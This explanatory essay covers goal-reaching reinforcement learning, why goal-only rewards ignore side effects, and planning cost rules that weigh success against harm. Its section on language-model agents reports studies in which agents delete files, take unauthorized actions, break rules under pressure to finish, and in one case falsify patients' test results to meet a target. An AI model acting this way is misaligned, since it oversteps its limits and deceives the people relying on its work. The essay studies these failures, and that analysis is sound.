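Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This is a goal-reaching problem in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the goal is a finished, correct answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward to make the reasoning shorter.

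Let p be a policy's success probability, L the average length of its successful answers, H the maximum length, and ε = 1 − γ. They prove that the discounted value is

p(1 − ε(L − 1)) + R, where |R| ≤ ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε².

As ε approaches 0, any difference in p outweighs the other terms, so the best policy has the highest success probability p and, among policies with the same p, the shortest length L. Like the step counts in Akella's toy problem, L leaves out failed attempts, but the omission is harmless here because L only breaks ties.

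The proof assumes a maximum length and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text. If the set of policies is also finite, the result holds for every discount factor γ above a single threshold below 1. That threshold can be very close to 1. In a version of the paper's example, one policy succeeds 90% of the time, in two steps, and another always succeeds, taking three or four steps with equal probability. The reliable policy has the higher value only if γ is above 0.932. If the quick policy succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.993.

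Long answers require a more careful choice of discount factor. At γ = 0.999 per token, shortening correct answers from 217 to 170 tokens raises their value from 0.80 to 0.84, so training would favor the shorter answers even if accuracy fell by 4%. Ayoub and colleagues look for the strongest discount that leaves training accuracy unchanged, rather than calculating the threshold for their models.

They also discount only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.5% to 1%, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers. The table compares models trained with and without discounting. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the other tests are harder.

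| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy looks stable partly because Ayoub and colleagues reported only discount factors that had preserved it in training. When they tried a range of discount factors on another small model, stronger discounting kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. The theorem predicts this pattern, but it describes the best possible policy and doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

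A discount factor close to 1 protects only the probability that the checker accepts the answer. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, it receives the same reward as for sound reasoning of the same length. Giving the mouse more time likewise protects only its chance of reaching the goal. Naderian and colleagues call their long-horizon policies safe, meaning that the trained agent reaches its goal reliably, not that it avoids danger while it learns. The mouse goes around the cat because a mouse that gets eaten never reaches the goal. If the cat woke up but never caught the mouse, the shortest path would always succeed, and the mouse would take it under the reliability threshold however much time it had. A longer horizon leads the mouse to avoid disturbing the cat, or anyone else along the way, only if disturbing them could stop it from reaching the goal.

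## Which harms the value function registers and which it ignores

In Naderian and colleagues' example, the mouse has no reason to avoid waking a cat that never catches it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase on the way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may give no weight to the others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test for irreversible side effects, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban, in which the agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal.

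### The argument premise by premise

Let a trajectory's *goal record* be the list of steps at which the agent is at its goal. The argument for indifference then runs as follows:

1. The value of an action is the average score of the trajectories that may follow it, and the score depends only on the goal record.
2. Two trajectories with the same goal record therefore have the same score, whatever else happens in them.
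3. A trajectory that never reaches the goal has an empty record and scores 0, whether it ends in a harmless stall or a fatal crash. All successes that arrive at the same step and stay also score alike.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so a harm that doesn't change the probability of any goal record doesn't change its choice.

By definition, all three value functions depend only on the goal record, the list of steps at which the goal is met. The ever-reach probability depends on whether the record contains any steps, the discounted hitting value on the earliest step, and the discounted occupancy on all of them. A trained critic takes the whole state as input, so a broken vase could change its output even if it doesn't affect the goal record. That change would be an estimation error, and nothing in training makes such errors favor the safe action.

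Some algorithms also score all failures alike by construction. Chang and Bansal's, for example, fixes the value of every failed end state at 0. But a stall counts as a failure only if it is permanent. If a robot stalls for five steps and then carries on, the delay only multiplies its value by γ⁵.

Scoring all failures equally also affects what an agent does when failure is certain or nearly certain. In a dead end, every action has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to limit the damage. A robot stuck at the foot of the stairs with its wheels grinding against someone's leg gains nothing by switching them off. If there is still a slight chance of success, the agent has a reason to take it, whatever the harm to others. If a robot has no chance of arriving by waiting and a one-in-a-thousand chance by forcing its way through a crowd, it will force its way through.

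The agent is indifferent between causing a harm and avoiding it only if the harm leaves exactly unchanged how likely the agent is to reach the goal by any given time. Such harms are probably rare, because most ways of causing damage also make the agent slightly faster or slower, or slightly more or less likely to reach the goal.

### A careful route and a shortcut

Suppose a robot can take either of two equally long routes to its goal. The careful route succeeds with probability 0.90, and otherwise the robot stalls without harming anyone. The shortcut succeeds with probability 0.91. It always does minor damage when it succeeds, such as scratching a door, and it injures a bystander when it fails. On a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1, the designer rates the minor damage at 0.1 and the injury at 10.

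| | Careful route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Harm if it succeeds | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harm if it fails | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.991 |
| Net worth | 0.90 | −0.081 |

The shortcut's expected harm is 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 10 = 0.991, and its net worth is 0.91 − 0.991 = −0.081. By the designer's figures, leaving the robot switched off would be better than letting it take the shortcut. The robot still takes it because doing so raises the probability of success by one percentage point. In 10,000 trips, this choice produces 100 more deliveries, 9,100 scratched doors and 900 injured people.

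Changing the discount factor doesn't help. Both routes take n moves, so discounting multiplies both values by γ^n and the shortcut stays ahead. The result also doesn't depend on the high rating for the injury. The shortcut would be worth 0.819 if the designer counted only the scratches, or 0.01 if only the injuries, and both figures are below 0.90.

The robot accepts about 99 units of expected harm for each extra unit of success, but it hasn't learned this exchange rate. It would make the same choice if the designer rated the injury at ten million, because its value function doesn't include the rating. If the shortcut's success probability were 0.89, the robot would take the careful route and appear considerate. An observer could not tell from this that raising the probability by two percentage points would change the robot's behavior.

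An agent with this value function therefore chooses harm whenever the harmful option has even slightly better odds of reaching the goal. The harm itself doesn't have to help. In the delivery example, the injury is only a side effect of the route the agent takes. Let p₀ be the highest success probability that any harmless policy achieves, and let p\* be the highest that any policy achieves. Since p\* is taken over all policies, including the harmless ones, it can't be lower than p₀, and whenever it is higher the agent causes harm. Adding harmful options can raise p\* but never lowers it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly warns that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

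How often harm raises the probability of reaching the goal is an empirical question. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that this is common among agents that make phone calls for a customer. Such an agent can resolve more disputes, at least in the short term, if it phones outside business hours, keeps calling someone who has declined contact or bypasses a bank's authentication steps. In many other cases harm makes the task harder to complete, so the value function gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

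### Harms that affect arrival

A harm lowers the value if it disables the agent, as falling down the stairs does. The reduction equals the lost chance of arriving, regardless of how severe the harm is. If the delivery robot landed on somebody at the foot of the stairs, its route would still have a value of 0.583. At γ = 0.99, a collision that delays the robot by five steps reduces its remaining value by about 5%, whether it hits a cardboard box or a child.

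Other people can make a harm lower the value by stopping the robot when they notice it. Because the stop causes the drop, the agent also gains by causing only harms that nobody notices. In the example, the robot has already failed, so the value is the same whether or not people notice the injury.

Lasting damage can also lower the value, depending on the goal map. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a test that a state passes or fails. In the strictest version, a state passes only if it matches the goal state completely. If the vase is whole in the goal state and the robot can't repair it, then breaking it makes the goal unreachable, even if the robot can still drive to the right place.

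A goal map that keeps only positions removes this protection. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm only had to get one object to the right position. The state also included every object's rotation, so it could show that something had fallen over without this affecting success. Naderian and colleagues' simulated car has to reach the right location but can point in any direction. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) describe a robot whose goal includes its speed as well as its location, so it must arrive at a standstill. Each map fits its task, but none was meant to describe the condition of the surroundings.

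The choice of map can reverse the decision between the two routes. With a position-only goal, the robot takes the shortcut, because its value is 0.91 and the careful route's is 0.90. If the goal is a full state in which the door is unscratched, the shortcut's value is 0, because the robot scratches the door every time it gets through that way. The robot then takes the careful route.

However, a full-state goal treats all lasting damage as total failure. If the careful route succeeded only one time in twenty and the shortcut always succeeded but left a scratch, the robot would still choose the careful route, although the shortcut would be worth 0.9 and the careful route 0.05. Full-state goals also don't distinguish between failures. If the shortcut left the door undamaged but still injured a bystander when it failed, its value would be 0.91 again and the robot would take it.

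Transient harm doesn't count if it is undone before the agent reaches the goal, even when the goal specifies the full state. A robot might frighten someone, block a fire exit for a minute, or knock over a chair and pick it up again, and still satisfy the goal if everything is back in place when it arrives. The hitting value also ignores harm after arrival, because the attempt ends at that point. Under the occupancy value, later harm can count, but only if it means the agent is no longer at the goal.

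| Harm | Position-only goal | Full-state goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the agent | Lowers the chance of success | Lowers the chance of success |
| Delays the agent | Lowers the discounted value | Lowers the discounted value |
| Lasting damage, but the agent arrives | No effect | Counts as failure |
| Damage undone before arrival | Only the lost time counts | Only the lost time counts |
| Further damage in an attempt that fails anyway | No effect | No effect |

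### Ties, noise and relabelled failures

If both routes succeeded with probability 0.90, their values would be equal, and any preference between them would come from errors in the critic. Such errors could reverse the ranking even with the actual gap of 0.01.

Suppose the critic's error for each route is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The critic then scores the shortcut higher in 56% of training runs. That figure would fall to 50% if the shortcut's true chance of success were 0.90, and to 44% if it were 0.89. Noise makes the agent less consistent about choosing the route with better odds, whether or not that route is the harmful one, and the amount of harm doesn't enter the calculation.

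Ties are more common with the ever-reach probability because it doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. A safe route and a destructive one tie whenever both are certain to lead to the goal.

Every goal-reaching value function teaches the agent to avoid harms that stop it, but hindsight relabelling can weaken this one protection. The relabelled memory contains too few of the accidents that keep the robot from its goal, which Schramm and colleagues call survivorship bias. They compare the resulting behaviour to running red lights. In a small grid, one path to the goal led past a square with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. The agent trained with relabelling took this path and reached the goal less often than an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning.

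They also prove that, under some further assumptions, the bias should disappear in the important case of continuous goals. A substitute goal then practically never equals the commanded goal exactly, and the ideal Q-value for the commanded goal is correct. A neural network can still get this value wrong, because training on relabelled goals also changes its estimates for similar goals. Their method corrects the bias by reweighting the training examples.

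With the same relabelling as in the wet-floor example, the critic would estimate the risk of failure at 4.7% instead of 9% for the shortcut, and at 5.3% instead of 10% for the careful route. The robot would therefore still prefer the shortcut, and its critic would also underestimate how often the robot will injure someone.

Relabelling also teaches the agent to reach harmful states. Suppose the robot hits a bystander and comes to rest against them. With a position-only goal map, the relabelled record counts as a successful trip to that spot. With full-state goals, it counts as a successful attempt to produce a state that includes an injured bystander. In both cases the record earns the same reward as any other success. The robot therefore learns to reach a harmful state if someone commands it, but this doesn't make it seek out such states on its way to the dock, because the dock is then the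 commanded goal.

### Goals "other things equal"

A defender of goals could reply that people who ask for a parcel at the dock assume everything else will stay as it is, and don't want it there no matter what else happens. Wellman and Doyle (1991) formalized this idea in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. They split each outcome into whether the goal holds and everything else. Something is a goal if, however everything else is fixed, the outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the one in which it doesn't.

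Wellman and Doyle give the example of a monkey that wants bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas can differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, so achieving a goal doesn't necessarily make the monkey better off. Wellman and Doyle accept the probability of reaching the goal as a suitable measure when only two outcomes matter, which is approximately true in chess. But they note that chess players also care about draws and about a game's importance within a match.

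Under this definition, the goal alone doesn't rank the shortcut against the careful route, because "everything else" is never the same for both. The careful route leads to success or failure without harm, while the shortcut leads to success with a scratched door or failure with an injured person. If two harmless routes succeeded with probabilities 0.90 and 0.91, the second would rank higher under both the goal and the value function.

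Wellman and Doyle also prove that if A and B together are a goal, A alone is not necessarily a goal. A person who wants both the parcel at the dock and everyone unhurt may not want a delivery that hurts someone. Shortening the goal to delivery alone can therefore change which outcomes are desirable.

The "other things equal" reading shows that the person who gave the command didn't ask for the shortcut, but it doesn't determine which route the robot should take. Maximizing the chance of success settles that choice by treating everything except the goal as worth nothing, which is a much stronger claim than the original request implied. The robot therefore still needs information about those other things. Wellman and Doyle reach a similar conclusion and write that designers who want a unique rational choice must add more detail about the objectives.

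### Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents complete tasks using tools such as a command line or an email account. Developers often train them with pass-or-fail rewards, and users often judge them by results. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what these agents do while carrying out a task, but they don't trace the behavior to a value function, and many of the agents don't have a goal-conditioned critic.

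A common training method makes several attempts at the same task and increases the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. Li and Shi point out that when all attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Suppose four attempts succeed, but two of them also delete a user's files. All four score 1, so training doesn't discourage the deletion. If one of the two clean attempts fails instead, the average drops to 0.75. The destructive attempts are then 0.25 above the average and the clean ones are, on average, 0.25 below it, so training makes deletion more likely. This method has no value function, but it leads to the same indifference to harm and the same preference for harm that helps reach the goal.

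In Li and Shi's experiments, agents had to follow rules that did not affect whether the task was solved, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the simulated administration and customer-service tasks but broke these rules in nearly every attempt.

Li and Shi also trained a four-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It committed 3.71 violations per attempt when they rewarded only the outcome and 0.66 when they also penalized destructive commands. It took about 13 productive actions per attempt with the penalty and about 4 without it, so the drop in violations didn't come simply from doing less. However, the model solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either method, so the result is weak evidence about agents that usually succeed. The comparison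 also can't show whether outcome training caused the violations or merely failed to remove them.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked how often a model with seven billion parameters called an external tool as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Only the final answer affected the model's reward. The average number of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. If extra calls had made no difference to the reward, the number could have drifted up or down, so the steady rise suggests that they helped the model answer correctly at some stage of training. By the end, though, the model made more calls than the researchers estimated the problems could reasonably require. Unnecessary tool calls are only wasteful, but this reward would also ignore an injury that didn't change the final answer.

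*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 finished models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether each action was authorized. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as changing the wrong item or contacting someone it shouldn't have. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. It differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that achieved their goals about equally often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to the damage it does.

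In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in successful runs. In one task, the agent has to append one file to another with a script that doesn't add the text again if it is run twice. One agent solved this by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, four leading coding agents completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They succeeded but caused the specified harm in 58.2% of all runs, and succeeded without causing it in 37.0%.

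These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Chen and colleagues rewrote ordinary tasks until a weaker agent succeeded and caused harm, then kept the best 150 of the 1,046 tasks they found. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 to be valid tests. Each test checks only the computer's final state, and only for a single harm. The tests would therefore miss an agent that loosened a file's access permissions and later restored them, and a full-state goal would miss it too.

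Performance targets can lead agents to break rules they were given in writing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent has both a target and ethical, legal or safety constraints. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model declared that the other 25 patients' test results were data entry errors and overwrote them with values that made the patients eligible.

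Across 12 models, violation rates, as judged by a panel of language models, ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25%. Agents broke rules even without a direct order to meet the target. GPT-5.5 committed violations in 17.5% of runs when the instructions demanded the result and in 25% when they only described it as desirable. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't support causal claims about training. The wide range of rates shows that models can work under such targets without breaking the rules.

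*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varies the pressure on an agent to finish its task. In each of the 97 office scenarios, the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule, for instance by making a payment that still lacks a required signature. Within the rules, it can at best finish part of the work and report back. Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models on the same tasks with and without instructions to keep going until the work was done. With these instructions, the agent also received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early.

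When the rule was in an internal document, the instructions raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. Most of the agents hadn't overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of these violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, and in 89% of a smaller sample the agent had written the rule down. The comparison used matched runs, so the increase can be attributed to the instructions and reminders. About half of the additional violations happened before any reminder arrived.

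When the user stated the same rule in the request, violations rose only from 4.7% to 8.5%. An agent that maximized only its chance of completing the task would break the rule equally often wherever it was written. These models evidently gave some weight to rules, but much more to rules in the request than to rules they found while working.

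## Cost rules for goals that may be missed

The shortcut has a higher value than the careful route, 0.91 to 0.90, because the robot's value function measures only the probability of reaching the goal and leaves out the damage to the door and the injury to the bystander. A designer can account for such harm by assigning each action a *cost*, a number that measures harm or expense separately from the goal reward. The designer must then decide how much cost to accept for each extra percentage point of success.

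Researchers in automated planning have proposed several cost rules for goals that may be missed. A planning program is given the transition probabilities and calculates a policy instead of learning one. Its costs are usually time, fuel or money, but the rules also work with the designer's ratings of harm, such as 0.1 for the scratch and 10 for the injury.

### A price on failure

Costs per move raise the same problem as step counts, because the average cost is infinite for any policy that might fail. Kolobov and colleagues remove the infinity by setting a finite penalty D for failure. In their example, a traveller with an expensive concert ticket remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time. An ordinary flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveller might miss the connection. Missing the concert only wastes the price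 of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the ordinary flight.

Charging D only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Take D = 4 and a state with a single action, which costs 0.5 and reaches the goal one time in ten. Its average cost is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, so this state looks worse than a dead end, although the agent could still succeed from it. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere by paying D, which caps the cost of every state:

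J(s) = min{D, min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]}.

C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and J(s) is the lowest average cost from s onwards. Giving up works like an extra action that leads straight to the goal at cost D. Every state then has a sure way to finish, so standard shortest-path algorithms can solve the problem.

The penalty controls the chance of success only indirectly. Suppose one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a second costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of D = 4 for missing the goal, the first has an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so the rule ranks them equally despite their different chances of success. The risky action ranks higher if the penalty is below 4, and the safe action if it is above 4.

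For the delivery robot, a larger penalty for failure makes the problem worse. If the only penalty is D for failing, the average penalty is 0.10D for the careful route and 0.09D for the shortcut. The shortcut has the lower average penalty for every positive D, because it fails less often and an injury is penalized the same as a harmless stall. Raising D from 1 to a million increases the shortcut's advantage from 0.01 to 10,000.

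The rule can choose the careful route if harms also count as costs. The shortcut then costs 0.991 + 0.09D on average and the careful route still costs 0.10D, so the rule chooses the careful route when D is below 99.1. At D = 1, the value the designer places on a delivery, the rule ranks the routes as the designer does. If the designer set D to 500 to make the robot more reliable, the rule would choose the shortcut, which would cost 45.991 on average, compared with 50 for the careful route.

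When the model counts the harm also matters. When the agent reaches a dead end, the rule adds the penalty D and stops, so it leaves out any later costs. If the model first records the collision as a dead end and then assigns a cost of 10 to the injury, the 10 is never counted. The designer has to either add the average harm to the cost of the move that risks it or give each kind of dead end its own penalty. If a stall has a penalty of 1, a penalty above about 1.11 for a failure that injures someone is enough to make the careful route better, even if the scratches have no cost.

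Giving up can prevent harm when success is unlikely. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through a crowd incurs a cost of D if it stops, and an expected cost of 0.999D plus the cost of the harm if it continues. It stops if the cost of the harm is more than a thousandth of D. If the cost rule doesn't include harm, the robot continues.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that when the penalty is above some finite threshold, the best policies are exactly those that maximize the chance of success and use cost to break ties. They know of no principled way to find that threshold in advance, but they write that it is usually easy to guess a large enough penalty by inspecting the problem. In 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of D = 500 was always large enough, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster than maximizing the chance of success directly.

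### Success first, cost second

For some failures, no finite penalty is sensible. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure can mean death and every route carries some risk. An infinite penalty gives all routes an infinite average cost, so average cost cannot rank them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore switch to a *probability-first rule*, which finds the policies with the highest chance of success and, among those, selects the one with the lowest average cost on trajectories that reach the goal.

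Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate P\*(s), the highest chance of reaching the goal from each state s.
2. Remove the dead ends and every action that doesn't achieve P\*(s).
3. Replace each remaining transition probability P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a) P\*(s′)/P\*(s), and solve the result as an ordinary shortest-path problem.

The new probabilities in step 3 describe only the attempts that succeed. For the shortcut, the probability of arriving becomes 0.91 × 1/0.91 = 1, and the probability of hitting the bystander becomes 0.09 × 0/0.91 = 0. The average cost is then 0.1, the cost of the scratch, so the injury is not counted when costs are compared.

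Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, keep success as the first priority but average the cost over all trajectories, including the cost of failed ones up to the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues' rule averages over successful trajectories only, and the difference matters when two policies are equally likely to succeed. Suppose the careful route and the shortcut both succeed with probability 0.90. The careful route costs 0.2 when it succeeds, for a scuff mark, and nothing when it fails. The shortcut costs 0.1 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails. Under Kolobov and colleagues' rule, the shortcut is better because 0.1 is less than 0.2. Under the 2017 rule, the careful route is better because its average cost is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the shortcut's is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09.

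The original example has no tie, so both rules select the shortcut regardless of the costs. Exact ties are common in small planning problems, where several policies may be certain to succeed. They would be rare for a robot that estimates its chances of success from experience, because two estimates are hardly ever exactly equal.

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to probability-first rules and prove that, under such a rule, an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success can justify an arbitrarily large increase in cost. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving two hours later with probability 0.998, so a probability-first rule always selects leaving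 at once.

### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado's alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), starts from two preferences between completed attempts. Any attempt that reaches the goal is better than any that doesn't, whatever they cost. Between two attempts that reach the goal, the cheaper one is better. They score each attempt as

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't,

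where C is the total cost, u is a function that falls as cost rises, and K is a bonus for success. The best policy has the highest average score. Both preferences hold if u stays between fixed limits and K is larger than the distance between those limits.

Freire and Delgado point out that the first preference is stronger than Wellman and Doyle's "other things equal" reading of a goal. Wellman and Doyle compare success and failure at the same cost, while GUBS ranks the highest-cost success above the lowest-cost failure. If the costs are harms, a delivery that injures ten people ranks above a harmless stall. The delivery robot's designer would reject that ranking because they rate one injury at ten times the value of a delivery.

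This priority applies to single attempts. When GUBS compares policies, it can accept a lower chance of success in return for a lower cost, but only within a limit. A policy with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

P′/P > K/(K + R),

where R is the distance between the limits of u. With R = 1 and K = 1, no policy that succeeds less than half the time can beat one that always succeeds. With K = 90, the careful route can't beat the shortcut, whatever the harms, because 0.90/0.91 equals 90/91. The limit holds in every problem, so the designer can choose K without first studying the map. A fixed failure penalty gives no such guarantee, and Freire and Delgado prove that for any D there is a problem in which the rule prefers a policy with a lower chance of success.

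One test of GUBS used a river 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. The agent starts near the waterfall and has to reach the opposite bank. Walking round by the bridge always succeeds but takes 201 moves. Swimming is shorter, but each stroke carries the agent a square downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version. With u(C) = exp(−0.1C) and K = 1, the agent succeeded with probability above 0.96 in all three versions, although the theory guaranteed only 0.5.

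GUBS did less well in the strongest current, where it achieved a lower chance of success at a given cost than a failure penalty or a discount factor did. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the shape of u, and a flatter curve gave better results. Since the simpler rules offered trade-offs that were at least as good, the main advantage of GUBS is that its settings have a known meaning in every problem.

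#### Why a worse injury hardly matters

In the delivery example, take u(C) = exp(−C), where C is the total harm. The careful route causes no harm, so it scores 1 + 0.90K. The shortcut scores

0.91 exp(−0.1) + 0.09 exp(−10) + 0.91K ≈ 0.8234 + 0.91K.

The careful route scores higher if 0.01K is less than 0.1766, that is, if K is below about 17.7. The two preferences also require K to be above 1, so under GUBS the robot behaves well with a wide range of bonuses.

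However, the limit barely changes with the severity of the injury. The table compares it with the limit for a linear score, u(C) = −C, which the designer used to calculate each route's net worth, with K = 1.

| Rating of the injury | Largest bonus for careful route, exp(−C) | Largest bonus for careful route, −C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.66 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 14.35 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 17.659 | 99.1 |
| 1,000 | 17.660 | 9,009.1 |

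With the exponential score, an injury rated 10 already removes almost all the utility an attempt can lose, so raising the rating to 1,000 changes almost nothing. The linear score has no floor, and its limit keeps rising. This limit is the same as for the failure penalty D, because adding a bonus for success ranks policies the same way as subtracting an equal penalty for failure, provided both scores also subtract the harm.

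With the flatter curve u(C) = exp(−0.01C), GUBS distinguishes clearly between ratings of 10 and 1,000, but at a rating of 10 the shortcut wins for every permitted bonus. The careful route wins there only if K is below 0.95, and K must be at least 1. The utility u also needs a lower bound. Without one, a success with a high enough cost would score below a low-cost failure, which the first preference rules out.

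The cost of waiting also matters. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs*, assume that every action has a positive cost, as is usual in planning. An attempt that never reaches the goal then has an infinite total cost and a utility of 0, whether the robot has stalled or hurt someone. If the cost per move is tiny, the limit on K in the delivery example drops to about 7.7 and no longer depends on how the injury is rated. The injury matters in the table above only because standing still has no cost there.

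#### Why the agent has to remember past costs

For all the earlier rules, the current state is enough to choose the best action. Under GUBS, the best action can also depend on the cost so far, because the same extra cost lowers a curved utility by less when the total is already high.

The more harm a trip has already caused, the less any further harm counts. If the robot has already caused harm C when it chooses between the two routes, the harm part of both scores is multiplied by exp(−C), while the bonus keeps its full value. The careful route then wins only if K is below 17.7 × exp(−C). With K = 10, the robot still takes the careful route after scratching five doors, when the limit is 10.7, but it takes the shortcut after scratching six, when the limit is 9.7.

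Freire and colleagues prove that with an exponential utility, the best policy stops changing once the total cost passes a finite value. From then on, it prioritizes the chance of success. Their algorithm first calculates this final policy and the cost beyond which it applies. It then works backwards from that cost to zero, finding the best action for every combination of state and cost so far. The result is exact if the costs are whole numbers or fractions with a common denominator, but the table of actions can take up a lot of memory.

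Crispino and colleagues avoid storing the full table by planning during the trip. Before each action, their program simulates many possible continuations, scores each by its total cost and whether it reaches the goal, and takes the action with the best average score. The method gives only an approximate answer, and they conclude that it suits some applications and problems better than others.

### Counting only the trips that succeed

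*Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) lets the operator set a minimum probability of success and, subject to that minimum, minimizes the average cost of successful trips. The motivating example is a fleet of firefighting drones. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire, so the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly.

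#### The failure-seeking bias

Their rule responds to a flaw in methods that average the cost over all trips. In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise ends in a dead end after a cost of 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky route averages

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

The planner therefore takes a route that fails more often and is slower even when it succeeds, because failing early adds little to the average. Roche and colleagues call this a *failure-seeking bias*. The bias is strongest when giving up carries no penalty, since the average then falls to 13. In this example it disappears once the penalty exceeds about 11.7.

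A floor on the success probability limits the bias but doesn't remove it. With a floor of 0.4, the risky route is still allowed and still has the lower average. Raising the penalty can make the floor irrelevant. In one test problem, a penalty of 50 gave a success probability of about 0.94 even with a floor of only 0.15, and a penalty of 100 raised it to 1 at every floor.

#### Calculating the best policy

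The new objective is the average cost over all trips, with failures entered as 0, divided by the probability of success. Standard methods for problems with cost limits need a plain sum as the objective, so Roche and colleagues turn this ratio into a series of sums. They assume that costs are whole numbers and that each trip has a fixed budget, and they count a trip that exceeds its budget as a failure.

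The algorithm starts with a guess λ for the lowest average cost of a successful trip. It gives each arrival a score of C − Λ and each failure 0, where C is the trip's total cost and Λ is λ plus an extra reward for success. It then finds the policy with the lowest average score by working backwards through all combinations of state and cost so far. If this policy's success probability is below the floor, the algorithm increases the extra reward. Once the policy meets the floor, its average cost on successful trips becomes the new λ, and the process repeats until λ stops changing.

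As under GUBS, the best action can depend on the cost so far. The agent may also have to choose at random between two policies before it starts. In the delivery example, a minimum success probability of 0.905 is halfway between the two routes' success probabilities, so the robot would choose between the routes with equal probability before each trip.

Roche and colleagues tested the method on 16 problems. In nine, a vehicle may get a flat tyre after each move, and in all but one of these, spares are available only along the longer route. The other seven involve a river like Freire and Delgado's. The average cost of successful trips was 10% to 23% lower than under a probability-first rule in the tyre problems and 23% to 50% lower in the river problems. A standard method with a failure penalty and the same floors achieved reductions of 0% to 7% in the tyre problems and 0% to 40% in the river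 problems. These figures average over 20 floors, including low ones that let most trips fail, so much of the reduction comes from taking more risk.

#### The missing bystander

With a floor of 0.90 or lower, this rule sends the delivery robot along the careful route, because successful trips have a cost of 0 on that route and 0.1 on the shortcut. The choice depends only on the scratch, so it would be the same whether the injury rating were 10 or ten million.

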